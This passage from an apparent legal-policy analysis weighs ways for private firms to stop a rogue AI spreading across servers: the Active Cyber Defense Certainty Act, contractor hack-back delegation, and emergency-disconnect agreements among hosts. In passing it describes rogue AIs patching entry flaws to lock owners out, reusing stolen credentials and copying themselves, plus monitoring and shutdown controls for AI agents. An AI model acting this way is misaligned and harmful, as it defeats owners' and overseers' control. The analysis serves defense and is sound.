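The law stops some capable firms from acting beyond their own networks. In an example from Raghavan and colleagues, an email company had found a flaw in a gang's ransomware tools. The company might well exploit that flaw if Congress allowed it.

Many victims face other obstacles before the law stops them. Hugging Face's weak point in July was its own alert system, so a right to enter the container on Modal would not have helped the company respond sooner. Most firms also lack the skill to break into a machine that an expert attacker is defending. An AI that enters a server through a flaw may then fix the flaw, leaving the victim with no easy way in.

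Supporters also complain more broadly that the law restricts defenders while a rogue AI can use any machine it manages to enter. This is true of each victim but less true of defenders as a group, because hosting companies are private defenders too and have authority over their own machines. A hosting company can disconnect a server from outside without finding a flaw in it, whatever the program running on it does. This power is usually more reliable than the one supporters want to give victims.

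Hosts may choose not to act on a warning. The 2015 Act does not require them to respond, and section 106 does not protect them from a customer's lawsuit if they disconnect the wrong server. Congress could change either rule. The Ransomware Task Force, which Stener cites, recommended in 2021 that service providers be able to act against malicious infrastructure without fear of liability, and that firms be free to block traffic in good faith. This would give cautious hosts more reason to help without letting anyone into a stranger's computer. Congress would have to decide whether customers should still receive compensation when a host wrongly disconnects their server.

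### Proposals to let private firms act

Parker compares Huang's plan with two others, a bill to amend the CFAA and a 2016 proposal by Jeremy and Ariel Rabkin to reinterpret it. Stener has since developed the Rabkins' idea. Agreements among hosts are another possibility and could rely on existing law.

| Proposal | Who acts | Government's role | New statute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act | The victim | The FBI acknowledges a notice and may give advice | Yes |
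| Huang's self-help plan | The victim | Receives a notice and justification | Yes |
| Rabkins' and Stener's delegation plans | Firms that an agency selects | Authorizes and supervises the work | No, on their reading of section 1030(f) |
| Agreements among hosts | Firms that the host has authorized in writing | None required | No |

### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act

Representative Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have given victims a defense to criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for entering "the computer of the attacker" to gather information. They could have done so to identify the attacker, disrupt continuing unauthorized activity, or watch the attacker's methods.

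The bill allowed only "qualified defenders" with a high degree of confidence in the attacker's identity to act, and it required them to take extreme caution to avoid affecting intermediary computers. A defender first had to notify a cyber task force led by the FBI and wait for it to acknowledge the notice. The notice had to describe the breach, the target, and the steps for preserving evidence and preventing damage to intermediaries. A defender could also ask the FBI to review its plan, but it did not need the FBI's approval.

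Graves compared the idea to a neighborhood watch that would help law enforcement work faster. In 2019 he had 18 cosponsors from both parties, but nobody introduced a matching bill in the Senate, and neither version got past committee in the House. Stener attributes this to three main concerns:

- **Skill and attribution.** The bill never defined a "qualified defender", so a firm with no experience might have considered itself qualified.
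- **Foreign policy.** A firm might attack a foreign government's hackers without realizing it, and draw the United States into a dispute.
- **Incomplete protection.** Firms could still face civil suits and charges under other laws, and the FBI might not have time to review their plans.

Critics were right that the bill left firms open to lawsuits, but that liability also protected innocent owners. If a firm had damaged the design studio's server, the studio could still have sued.

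The bill would probably not have helped much against a rogue AI. It defined an attacker as "a person or an entity" that was the source of a persistent intrusion, and software acting alone may be neither. The studio owns the server, so the server looks more like an intermediary than "the computer of the attacker". The bill also required an intrusion into the victim's computer, and password guessing might not count as one until a guess succeeded. The payments company would have struggled to use the bill to justify deleting the program.

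### Delegating the work to contractors

Under the Rabkins' plan, federal agencies would choose security firms and authorize them to act on the government's behalf. The plan relies on section 1030(f), the CFAA's exemption for law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The Rabkins thought information gathering was the most promising use and left more aggressive operations for further study.

Stener proposes a regulated industry of contractors that would hack back for ransomware victims. The FBI or the Department of Homeland Security would assign the work, approve each operation and review it afterwards. The contractors would need a facility security clearance, the government's decision that a company may handle classified information. Stener suggests that established firms such as CrowdStrike and Mandiant could do the work because they have experience identifying attackers.

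Stener compares these firms to private military contractors, which made up about half of the American force in Iraq and Afghanistan. The comparison shows that the government is used to delegating dangerous work, but it also shows the risks. In 2007, Blackwater contractors were involved in a shooting at Nisour Square in Baghdad that brought the whole industry under scrutiny. A security clearance would help keep secrets safe, but it would not show that a company could tell an attacker's server from one belonging to an uninvolved business.

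Two court cases in 2024 bear on whether section 1030(f) can protect a contractor. In *Naicom v. Dish Network*, a broadcaster in Puerto Rico accused federal agents and two private companies of illegally entering its computers during a piracy investigation. A federal district court dismissed the CFAA claim against the companies as well as the agents because search warrants covered their actions. An appeals court affirmed the dismissal in December 2025 but declined a request to issue an opinion. In *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, a California court rejected the same defense from an Israeli spyware company, which had not made even an initial showing that the exemption applied.

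Stener reads the cases as support for delegation, and *Naicom* shows that a private company can benefit from the exemption. But a judge had authorized the searches in that case, so it is little guide to an operation that only an agency has approved. The California ruling left that question open.

Parker thinks the Rabkins' plan may be the least risky of the three he compares, because the government would keep unqualified firms out. He concludes that federal law enforcement should approve operations one at a time, and warns that deputizing firms could raise problems under international law. Close supervision makes it easier to describe an operation as the government's own, which helps the contractor under the CFAA. It also makes it harder for the United States to deny responsibility if the contractor damages, for example, a foreign hospital.

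The August 2026 memorandum adopted much of this approach, with contracts and written approval for each operation, but only against foreign criminal groups. Section 1030(f) has no such limit. If Stener's reading is correct, a president could extend the government program to rogue AIs without asking Congress to amend the CFAA. Constitutional limits on searches would still apply to American machines, and foreign law would apply abroad.

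A contractor chasing a fast-moving AI would probably want to use AI agents. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, written shortly after the memorandum, warns that such agents could hit the wrong targets, interfere with other American operations or provoke a military response. It recommends testing them on simulated networks, monitoring them in real time, keeping logs that nobody can alter, and ensuring that operators can shut them down. It also recommends restricting them to targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk. These conditions are sensible, but monitoring works only if people act on the alerts, and OpenAI's staff let their test continue after an alert in June.

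### Agreements among hosts

Hosts could allow much faster action by agreeing in advance to let chosen outsiders act on their machines. This would not require a new law, because the 2015 Act already recognizes written consent, and a host's consent also makes the entry authorized under the CFAA.

Suppose the design studio rents a virtual machine, and a rogue AI takes it over at three in the morning. The host's abuse desk is closed until eight. Under an agreement, the payments company sends its evidence to a security firm the host has approved. The security firm checks the evidence and tries to reach the host. After 15 minutes without an answer, it disconnects the machine using a control the host has given it. The studio's files remain intact, and the host can reconnect the machine when its staff arrive.

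A workable agreement would have to settle several things:

- **Permitted measures.** Disconnecting a machine should require less evidence than pausing it, and deleting files should require the most.
- **Tenants' consent.** The host would need terms of service that let outsiders disconnect or enter a tenant's machine during an attack.
- **The host's own interest.** The agreement should explain how stopping an attack protects the host, as the Act requires.
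- **Mistakes.** The members might create a fund to compensate tenants whom they disconnect by mistake.

This arrangement would avoid several problems with hacking back. The host knows which customer uses which machine, so the security firm is less likely to target the wrong machine. Foreign hosts could join too. Computer crime laws in other countries also generally depend on whether access was authorized, so the host's consent would remove much of the legal risk there, although local privacy law would still apply.

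The agreement would also hold up better than most sharing arrangements if the 2015 Act lapsed, because the host's consent would still count as authorization under the CFAA. But the members would lose the Act's protection against wiretap and antitrust claims, so they might have to stop reading traffic or coordinating some of their decisions until Congress renewed the Act.

Emergency access would attract attackers. The agents in July were good at finding and reusing stolen credentials, and a rogue AI that obtained the security firm's key could use it to enter every member's network. The safest design would give outsiders a control that can only disconnect machines. An AI that stole it could still cause outages, but could not use it to install copies of itself.

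RAND's exercise gives some support to this kind of planning. Participants wanted a detailed plan, in place before a crisis, for finding compromised systems and shutting them down. They also recognized that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information and on private companies to turn systems off. Smith and colleagues do not propose agreements among hosts, but such agreements would make part of that plan usable by companies.

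The main weakness is that the hosts willing to sign would probably have helped anyway. An agreement might still cut their delay from hours or days to minutes, which could be enough to make the number of copies fall. It would do nothing about a host that promises criminals it will ignore complaints. Members could refuse to carry traffic from hosts that did not sign, but they would need to be careful, because the Act's antitrust exemption does not permit boycotts. The legal risk would be lower if each network decided for itself to block a host that was sending attacks.
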